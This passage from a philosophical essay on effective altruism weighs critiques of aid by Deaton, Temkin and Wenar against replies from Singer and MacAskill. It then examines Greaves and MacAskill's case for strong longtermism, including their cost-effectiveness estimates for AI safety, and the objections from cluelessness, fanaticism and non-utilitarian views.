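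Staffing matters because effective altruists can switch to an option only if somebody has estimated its value. Estimates take researchers' time, and a programme that hands out bed nets is far easier to assess than a movement for land reform. If researchers start with what they know how to count, they never estimate the value of land reform, and donors who compare estimates never consider it. This can happen even if everyone involved thinks politics is important.

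Crary (2024) makes the stronger charge that effective altruists mostly neglect justice movements or dismiss them as ineffective without having the resources to judge this. Lechterman blames the habit of equating effectiveness with measured impact. If nutritionists could test only for short-term effects, he says, sugar would look like the best food. He suggests funding research into how aid affects institutions, which an effective altruist could support.

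MacAskill answers the charge of bias by saying that poor odds of success explain the neglect of campaigns just as well. That may be true of any particular campaign, but outsiders can't tell poor odds from bias unless effective altruists publish the estimates that led them to reject the campaign.

### What the spending shows

The best evidence would be a list of political options that researchers had assessed and rejected, with their figures. Spending figures are weaker evidence, but they are public. MacAskill reports that Open Philanthropy spent about $281 million in 2017, including $118 million on global health and development. It spent $10 million on criminal justice reform and another $10 million on a mixed group of causes that included land use, macroeconomic policy and immigration. Programmes explicitly for political reform received at most about 7 per cent of the total, though some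 of the money for animal welfare and pandemic preparedness will also have paid for campaigning and policy work.

GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* covers $427 million that GiveWell directed between February 2025 and January 2026. Malaria programmes received 39 per cent, vaccination 12 per cent and treatment for malnutrition 9 per cent. No category is labelled political reform, although some grants promote policy changes or pay for advice to governments. GiveWell chose to specialize in health and poverty, so its figures are weak evidence about the movement as a whole. However, 71 per cent of the money went to programmes other than those of its best-proven charities.

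Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a better test because it funds both health programmes and advocacy. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it raised that allocation from $175 million to $1 billion. One of its reasons was that delivering health programmes can absorb additional money more easily than advocacy or scientific research. This is an explanation other than bias, because a small campaign group may do more good per dollar than a bed-net charity and still have no use for another $100 million.

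Another of its reasons was that GiveWell's work has stronger feedback loops. This is closer to what the critics suspect, since a funder who values quick feedback will tend to favour whatever it can measure. Otis Reid, who runs Coefficient Giving's global health work, thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for this.

### Singer's answers on worms, consent, democracy and justice

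Deaton had attacked GiveWell for supporting deworming (treating children for intestinal parasites), saying this contradicted the latest review by Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical research. In *Boston Review*, Singer replies that GiveWell had already responded to Cochrane and that readers can judge for themselves. He doesn't address the question, though the disagreement was serious. Cochrane's reviewers pooled 45 studies, found few health benefits and couldn't tell whether school attendance improved. Many economists doubted that those studies were relevant and relied instead on a 2004 study of schools in western Kenya by Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer.

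In 2015 a deworming programme ranked fourth on GiveWell's list. The main hope for deworming is that treated children will earn more as adults, so cost per life saved is a poor measure of its value. By September 2025, none of the four charities in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* did deworming, and in GiveWell's 2025 accounts deworming received about $1.4 million, a third of one per cent of the total. The change supports Singer's claim that effective altruists move their money, though here they moved it to other health programmes.

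Deaton also asked why nobody had invited the poor to help decide. Singer answers that health programmes rarely force a choice between people's welfare and their wishes, and that the charity GiveDirectly gives cash, which nobody has to accept. This answers the worry about coercion, but Deaton had also cited polls in which Africans had other priorities. A mother who is free to refuse a net still has no say in whether the money is spent on nets. Cash would give her that say, but GiveDirectly isn't one of GiveWell's top charities, and most of the $4.7 million it received in 2025 was for testing versions of its programme that might do more good per dollar.

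Agnes Binagwaho, then Rwanda's health minister, responded to Deaton's charge that health aid had won support for oppressive rule there, but Singer did not. On her blog, Dr. Agnes (2015), she called Deaton's comments absurd and pointed to universal access to health insurance and a historic fall in maternal deaths. Deaton could accept both points, since his complaint was about what the government gained in return.

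Reich asked whether effective altruists prefer technocracy to democracy. Singer points out that Jeremy Bentham and his utilitarian followers led the movement for democratic reform in Britain, and says that democracy helps to align a government's interests with those of its people. This answers Reich's question about utilitarians in general. But if democracy is valuable because it makes governments accountable, then Deaton's fear that aid weakens accountability is an objection on Singer's own terms. Singer doesn't estimate how large this effect is.

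He answers Gabriel that effective altruists have no official position on justice, and that not all of them agree with GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who values justice only as a means. MacAskill, by contrast, thinks effective altruists are unlikely to work on an injustice if they believe something else would do more good, even if the injustice would remain. Gabriel's complaint was about how effective altruists choose whom to help, and their private beliefs about justice don't change how they choose.

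The historian Catherine Tumber claimed that Matt Wage, the former Princeton student on Wall Street, harms the world's poor through his work. Singer fairly asks how she knows this, but the case for taking such a job also depends on an estimate of the harm it does. Singer then argues that someone who objects to quantifying must be willing to prevent blindness in a few people when the same money would prevent it in many more. This doesn't follow, because one can agree that preventing a thousand cases of blindness is better than preventing ten and still deny that anyone can put blindness, schooling and political freedom on one scale.

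### MacAskill's reply to Temkin

The philosopher Larry Temkin helped Singer launch a chapter of Giving What We Can, but later came to worry that aid does harm that donors never see. His *Being Good in a World of Need* (2019) explains that aid groups pay more than governments in poor countries can, so a nurse or an engineer may leave a public post to work for one, perhaps even as a driver. The aid group counts what the nurse achieves there, without anyone counting what her hospital has lost. Temkin also takes up Deaton's argument that governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes have less reason to listen to them, and can blame the aid groups when things go wrong.

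In *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (2019), MacAskill objects that Temkin argues from possibilities. Words such as "may" and "might" appear over 150 times in Temkin's article, and nearly all its facts come from one chapter by Deaton. MacAskill also points out that buying goods from poor countries could do harm in many of the same ways as aid.

He then separates aid for economic growth from aid for health. He thinks someone who trusts the statistical studies should conclude that aid modestly increases growth, and someone who doesn't should be agnostic, because there are only about 80 countries to compare and donors tend to give more to the poorest ones. Aid for health has a much clearer record. International aid paid for a third of the eradication of smallpox, which has saved over 60 million lives since 1980. Deaton himself had written that aid for health may do good on balance.

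MacAskill also argues that the effectiveness of the average aid programme is irrelevant to a donor who can choose the best. If someone claimed that turmeric relieves depression, he says, we wouldn't learn much by asking how often herbal remedies work. His example of a good programme is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Many studies show that nets prevent malaria, and the foundation's surveys find over 80 per cent of its nets still hanging six months after distribution. The report that people were using nets for fishing rested on one study near Lake Tanganyika. MacAskill admits that nets probably contribute to insecticide resistance and may undermine local sellers or draw skilled workers away from other jobs, but he sees no solid case for serious long-run harm.

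The estimated cost of saving a life has risen since *Doing Good Better*, which put it at $3,400. GiveWell estimates that its grants to the foundation in 2022–2024 saved a life for about every $5,500. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a joint grant with GiveWell of $276 million for about 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

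MacAskill is persuasive about fishing and averages, but the harms he discusses in the case of nets don't include the loss of accountability, which Deaton considers the most important. A survey can show whether a net is hanging over a bed, but not whether the family now expects less of its government. The growth studies help somewhat, since badly damaged institutions ought to slow growth, but they don't help anyone who takes the agnostic position that MacAskill also calls reasonable.

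He ends by arguing that even if all aid failed, rich people would have no excuse to keep their money. He estimates, with great uncertainty, that $10,000 could spare 1.2 million hens from battery cages or prevent 20 years of unnecessary imprisonment. This is a good reply to anyone who cites Deaton as a reason not to give. His estimates also show that effective altruists can try to quantify the effects of campaigns.

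### When good gifts add up to harm

Temkin argues that each donor may do good while all of them together do harm. In his version of Singer's pond example, a child is drowning in a reservoir that a million people drink from. If a passer-by stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer brain damage. If she dives in wearing it, its battery will very slightly pollute the water. Temkin thinks she should keep the watch on, but if 30,000 people did the same, the pollution could do more harm than they prevented.

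Suppose, for illustration, that each rescue spares a child a loss of 100 units of wellbeing and takes 0.0002 units from each of the million people, or 200 units in total. Temkin says most people would still favour the rescue, because they think a heavy burden on one person is worse than a larger total loss spread thinly over many people. But after 30,000 rescues, each of the million has lost 6 units, which is no longer trivial. Their combined loss is 6 million units, while the children have been spared a loss of 3 million. Deaton's view of aid has the same structure if each donation saves a life but makes a government very slightly less responsive to millions of citizens.

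MacAskill says the dilemma depends on two assumptions: that each gift does more harm than good in total, and that many small harms can never outweigh a few large ones. He rejects the first because of the evidence about GiveWell's charities. If each gift does more good than harm, so do a million gifts, unless the harm per gift grows as gifts accumulate. He knows of no evidence that it does.

He rejects the second because his definition of effective altruism includes the anonymity condition, under which it doesn't matter who has which level of wellbeing. He cites Matt Clark and Theron Pummer's argument that the two are incompatible. A simple case shows how they can conflict. It has 101 people, one at each level of wellbeing from 0 to 100. If the person at 0 rises to 100 and everyone else drops by 1, there is still exactly one person at each level, so the old and new outcomes are equally good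 under the anonymity condition. But someone who thinks small losses can never outweigh a large one must say the new outcome is better.

MacAskill designed the definition for people with many different moral views, but it excludes a principle that Temkin says most people find compelling, so it isn't neutral on this point. Anyone who holds that principle and follows the method would rank charities by a standard they reject.

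If small harms add up like any others, effective altruists should also include any slight loss of accountability in their estimate for bed nets, multiplied by the number of citizens affected. MacAskill's first answer therefore depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. When a grant supplies nearly every household in the Congo, its funders can't assume that its effect on the government is negligible.

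Temkin doesn't conclude that people should stop giving. If aid ended, unresponsive governments would still be there, and the poor would suffer now for the chance of better government later. Even if ending aid had the higher expected value, he would be reluctant to do it, because he thinks a decent person doesn't sacrifice people in need today to minimize need overall.

Temkin developed his case in a book, also called *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022). Lechterman, who drew on the book before it came out, praises its treatment of how aid can affect people's voice, autonomy and self-respect, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Cash grants protect these better than most other aid, but Lechterman warns that people who can rely on foreign cash have less reason to make demands on their own state.

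### Wenar's count of the dead

The philosopher Leif Wenar renewed the criticism in *Wired* in 2024. In *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2024), took Wenar's central premise to be that development aid is generally counterproductive, and noted that this would apply equally to official aid and to older charities. Wenar's stated position is milder, since he compares aid to a drug with known side effects and denies that its harms show it doesn't work.

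In *Leif Wenar's criticisms of effective altruism*, Pettigrew (2024) discusses Wenar's complaint that GiveWell doesn't tell donors plainly about the harms. Wenar wanted GiveWell's front page to show the deaths it believes it has caused as well as the lives it has saved. GiveWell answered that its research already allows for side effects and that most of the information in Wenar's article was on its website.

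In his reply to Temkin, MacAskill had already dealt with Wenar's example of nets used for fishing, and his demand that critics weigh harms against benefits applies to Wenar too. But the reply doesn't address the request for a separate count of deaths. A donor needs only the net figure to rank charities. But the people harmed by aid are often not the people it helps, whereas a patient takes a risky drug for her own benefit. Under the anonymity condition, this difference doesn't affect how good the outcome is, but it may matter a great deal to someone who believes in side constraints. MacAskill's definition leaves open whether harm of this kind violates one.

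## MacAskill's defence of longtermism and Singer's dissent

MacAskill has defended two claims about the far future. In *What We Owe the Future* he argues for longtermism, the idea that making the distant future go better is a key moral priority today. A reader can accept this and still give most of their money to bed-net charities, because there can be several key priorities. He and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves defend a much bolder claim, strong longtermism, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). The paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

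Their exact claim concerns the most important decisions people face today, which they take to be choosing a career and spending money that could go to any cause, whether the spender is a whole society or one donor. In those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future starts about a hundred years from now.

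### The comparison with bed nets

Greaves and MacAskill use bed nets to represent the most good that money can do in the near future. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They then ask whether $100 can do more for the far future. The answer depends on how many people will live and how much the money improves their prospects.

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴, because even a small chance that humanity settles the galaxy or creates conscious computers greatly increases the expected number. For readers who distrust such speculation, they repeat the calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure is based on ten billion people living on Earth each century for a million years.

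Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply a break-even point that they don't calculate themselves. Spending $1 billion on nets saves 250,000 lives. If 10¹⁴ people are yet to live, the same money does as much good when it cuts the risk of extinction by 250,000 ÷ 10¹⁴, or 2.5 in a billion. The last three columns below give their own estimates of lives saved per $100, to compare with 0.025 for nets.

| Expected future people | Break-even cut in risk per $1 billion | Finding large asteroids | Preparing for pandemics | AI safety |
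|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2.5 in a billion | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 in ten trillion | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10²⁴ | 2.5 in ten quintillion | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest population estimate, only AI safety does more good per dollar than bed nets, though pandemic preparation comes close. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 2.2 million, or 1.8 in a billion for each $1 billion. If saving a life costs $5,500, as GiveWell more recently estimated, the reduction needed to match bed nets falls to the same figure.

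The estimate for AI safety is 4,000 times the break-even point, but it is the least certain of the three. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Experts surveyed put the risk higher, at 1 to 10 per cent. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that nobody has hard evidence on how much the money would achieve. They also say that their argument depends on how neglected this work was in 2021, when the only major foundation focusing on it spent under $30 million a year. They aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. In a later chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view.

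Thorstad doubts the population estimates. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, cites his argument that we shouldn't expect a vast number of future people just because the planet will be habitable for another billion years. A higher risk of extinction makes safety work look more urgent, but it also shortens the future that the work protects. If humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last about ten more centuries, with 10¹¹ people in total. The break-even point then rises to 2.5 in a million, and AI safety beats nets by a factor of about four instead of 4,000.

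Wilkinson finds Chappell's reply to Thorstad persuasive. Greaves and MacAskill also answer that what matters here is the expected number of future people, not the most likely number. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred. So a critic has to be almost certain that the future will be short. This answer defends the high estimates, but most of the expected value then comes from outcomes that probably won't happen.

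### Without total utilitarianism

These sums add up everyone's wellbeing, as a utilitarian would. Greaves and MacAskill say this is a convenience and that the argument works without it. Someone who dislikes risk, for instance, has even more reason to prevent catastrophes. The argument is harder to defend to people who want to make lives go well but see no value in creating extra lives. On their view, nobody is worse off if trillions of people are never born, so most of the value in the table disappears. Setiya made a similar objection to *What We Owe the Future*. Greaves and MacAskill had accepted a year earlier that the case for preventing extinction might depend on controversial views about population.

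They reply by turning from extinction to AI. The future population could be vast whether or not an AI system, or a dictator who controls one, permanently took over the world. Safety work would make those people's lives better without adding to their number, and even someone who expects the future to be bad overall has reason to want that. By 2025 MacAskill was also proposing ways to stop bad outcomes other than extinction from becoming permanent.

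This is a good reply, but it's hard to combine with the low population estimate. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the population after an AI takeover might consist almost entirely of AIs, whose lives matter here only if they are conscious. The estimate of 10¹⁴ assigns zero probability to conscious computers. Anyone who is cautious on both points can rely only on the scenario in which the dictator keeps a large human population, and Greaves and MacAskill give no separate probability for that. Even if that scenario is a small part of the total risk, it could be enough to justify work on AI safety, which exceeds the break-even point by a wide margin.

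Their argument depends on the assumption that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs. They say the argument would fail if wellbeing counted even modestly less for each year of delay. Nearly all moral philosophers accept this assumption, but only 38 per cent of the economists in one survey did.

### Cluelessness

A trip to the shops may delay a stranger by a minute, change which child that stranger later conceives, and so affect who is alive in 500 years. If all acts have such effects, we may have no good basis for judging whether any act is good or bad overall. This is the problem of cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill think the trip's long-run effects cancel out in expectation, because the trip is as likely to lead to good results as bad ones. AI safety research is different because it aims at a particular result, and they think it is too pessimistic to say it is as likely to backfire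 as to succeed.

Greaves and MacAskill then consider the harder case of a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would probably have known nothing of the benefits of science and might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. We may be just as unaware of what matters most now. They reply that a careful person can include "everything I haven't thought of" among the possibilities and then act on their best estimates. Later learning something that changes those estimates would not show that the earlier choice was irrational.

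But to include the unknown possibilities in a calculation, one has to give them a value, and Greaves and MacAskill don't explain how. The medieval longtermist could therefore have followed their advice and still gone on a crusade. A value of zero would mean that unforeseen benefits and harms balance out. Persson and Savulescu (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, their response to MacAskill's optimism in *What We Owe the Future*. They agree with him that people rarely harm others just for the sake of it, but argue that harm is easier to do than good, so accidental effects are more likely to be harmful than beneficial.

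None of this shows that bed nets are better than AI safety work. A child who survives malaria may have descendants for thousands of years, and nobody knows what they will do. Greaves and MacAskill leave such effects out of their comparison, and so does GiveWell. Critics who cite cluelessness as a reason not to fund AI safety therefore need to explain why a donor may ignore the long-run effects of bed nets.

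Someone can also reject the figures. If the risk from AI were only 0.001 per cent, spending $1 billion removed 0.001 per cent of that risk, and 10¹⁴ people were yet to live, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same sum spent on nets. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination unreasonable but admit that this is contentious. They also suggest that people who can't yet judge the options could pay for research or invest the money for later use. Benjamin Franklin, for example, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and by 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million. Investing is sensible if better information is likely to come, but a donor who can't tell whether humanity's survival will be good overall also can't tell whether a larger fund for the future will be.

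### Fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die.

They offer two replies. One is that avoiding fanaticism may have unacceptable implications. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a chain of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of winning and a much bigger prize, until the last offers an enormous prize with a tiny probability. Anyone who consistently prefers the certain benefit to the last gamble must, at some point in the chain, refuse a slight drop in probability, however much bigger the prize becomes. That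 refusal seems too timid, but a person might still find it easier to accept than letting the thousand people die.

The other reply is that the probabilities aren't especially small. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, $1 billion has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. This is convincing for a government. A $10,000 donor, however, reduces the risk by only about one in ten billion, and they say that the answer is less clear for individuals. Thinking of all the donors together, as one can with the pesticide campaigns, doesn't help much, because humanity goes extinct only once or not at all, and even $1 billion would almost certainly make no difference to whether it does.

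The probabilities also shrink if a long future is unlikely. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021), a shorter version of the case, reaches 10¹⁴ people by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity survives for a billion years. The chance that $1 billion prevents a catastrophe and humanity then lasts that long is 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the cyclist's risk. Greaves and MacAskill are therefore right to call their conclusion on fanaticism tentative.

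### The argument for people who aren't utilitarians

An option can do the most good without being a duty. To show that people *ought* to favour the far future, Greaves and MacAskill add a premise: when the stakes are very high, no serious side constraints apply and the personal costs are fairly minor, one ought to choose a near-best option. They note its similarity to Singer's 1972 principle, and the shorter version, written with Thornley, adapts his example of a child in a pond. A passer-by may refuse to wade in for a child's football, even if her joy would outweigh the damage to his clothes, but he must wade in if she is drowning. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley think that work to prevent pandemics is more like saving the child than fetching the ball.

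The premise doesn't permit atrocities. Greaves and MacAskill say that the constraints against them may be absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to get a similar benefit. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. But such constraints don't protect the million people in Setiya's example.

In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Karri Heikkinen (2022) argues that the premise assumes too much about how benefits add up. Heikkinen imagines a choice between preventing every broken nail in the history of the universe and saving one person's life. The benefits of preventing the broken nails might add up to an enormous total, but many non-utilitarians would still save the person. Temkin relied on the same idea, that many small benefits may not outweigh a large benefit to one person, and MacAskill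 rejected it because it conflicts with the anonymity condition in his definition of effective altruism. He can't reject it for that reason here, since he is trying to persuade people who don't share his assumptions. Heikkinen thinks the idea matters for extinction because coming into existence is plausibly a smaller benefit to a person than escaping extreme poverty.

Heikkinen also describes a donor, Sarah, who can either give $1 million in cash to about a thousand very poor households or fund research on AI. The households would certainly benefit, while the research would give each future person only a tiny chance of benefiting. Someone who puts the strongest individual claim first would choose the households.

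Greaves and MacAskill reply to views of this kind with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. The expected benefit to any other individual from his fighting was tiny, but he may still have had a duty to fight. Heikkinen answers that most such views count small benefits but deny that these can outweigh a much stronger claim when one has to choose. Greaves and MacAskill admit in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, so their examples don't really answer the objection.

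The objection is less serious in practice if Greaves and MacAskill's figures are right. Heikkinen accepts that an identified person can't always come first, because saving one would then justify letting any number of unidentified people die. In Sarah's case, Heikkinen therefore assumes that AI research does more good than cash, but not overwhelmingly more. But Greaves and MacAskill think AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as nets even on their lowest population estimate. A net isn't certain to save anyone, either, as GiveWell expects its nets in the Congo to prevent about one death for every 1,300 nets.

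Other non-utilitarians deny that we have any general duty to make the world better. They think everyone should help others to some extent but may choose whom to help. A longtermist can reply with the case of a man who could end a famine by signing a form but doesn't bother because he prefers to support his local school. If he does wrong, strangers have some claim on his help whatever he prefers. But signing a form takes almost no effort, so the case doesn't show how much he must give up to help them.

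Andreas Mogensen objects in *Staking Our Future* that our choices affect which people will exist, so future people may have no complaint against a choice if they would never have been born without it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who will be born, yet governments clearly ought to limit climate change. Stefan Riedener argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He still thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now, which is about as much as the moderate longtermism of MacAskill's book requires.

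### Singer's warning

Singer accepts much of the reasoning that leads MacAskill to focus on the far future. He doesn't think that distance in time makes people matter less, and he once said that a 1 per cent risk of extinction would definitely be worth acting on. In 2024 he wrote a column on the conclusions of a conference about existential risks. But in an interview quoted in Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety 'Rather Speculative Long-Termism'?*, he complained that too many of effective altruism's resources were going into "rather speculative long-termism".

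Singer's doubts in these earlier interviews were mostly practical. He thought it was hard to know how likely an AI takeover was or how anyone could prevent it, and that it was perhaps 50 to 100 years away, a forecast that now looks much too slow. The article also fairly replies that not knowing how to prevent a disaster is a reason to fund research into it. Singer distrusted surveys in which AI researchers gave high estimates of the risk, because few of them had responded and they had an interest in making their field seem important.

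Singer made a different argument in *The Hinge of History* (2021), which begins with the claim, from Holden Karnofsky and the late philosopher Derek Parfit, that people alive now or in the next few centuries may decide whether intelligent life spreads through the galaxy. He grants that this could be true. But he warns that people who think about everything in terms of extinction can come to see today's problems as almost nothing, and can justify almost anything that improves humanity's chances. He notes that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history to justify their crimes. Singer doesn't suggest that any present longtermist would accept atrocities, but he points out that Marx didn't foresee Stalin's terror.

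Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a view can be dangerous and still be true. One of them added that someone could have made the same case against Singer's own campaign for animals, since billions of suffering animals might also seem to justify terrible acts. These objections are fair if Singer meant to refute longtermism, but his argument is reasonable as a warning about how people behave when they believe the stakes are enormous. Utilitarians need that warning more than most. Greaves and MacAskill can appeal to side constraints that are absolute or nearly so, but Singer, as a utilitarian, has to rely on their other point, that there is almost always a better way.

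One of Singer's two pieces of advice is that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on measures that also help people now and in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill's own pandemic estimate is for such a measure, since stronger health systems also treat ordinary illnesses. But they say the spending isn't designed specifically to prevent extinction, so a donor who follows Singer's advice might pass over something that reduces the risk more cheaply.

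Singer's other, bolder advice is to relieve poverty and educate people whether or not we live at the hinge of history. If we do, he writes, this is about as likely to improve the future as nearly anything else we could do, and if we don't, it will have been good anyway. MacAskill had already argued, in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), that we don't. But a longtermist who agrees with MacAskill could invest the money until a better opportunity comes, rather than spend it on poverty relief.

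Effective altruists favour bed nets because of what they do for people within a few years. Greaves and MacAskill think it possible but unlikely that nets are also the best way to improve the far future. That would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence", a phrase they take from Gregory Lewis. The same doubt applies to Singer's claim about poverty and education. To match Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety, $1 billion spent on poverty and education would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and Singer gives no reason to think that it would.

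An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) offers him some support. It argues that juster societies with better values would deal better with future crises, that only so much work aimed directly at the long-term future can be productive, and that many people lack the talents for it. This argument is stronger for someone choosing a career than for a donor, who can fund AI safety research without having the talent to do it.
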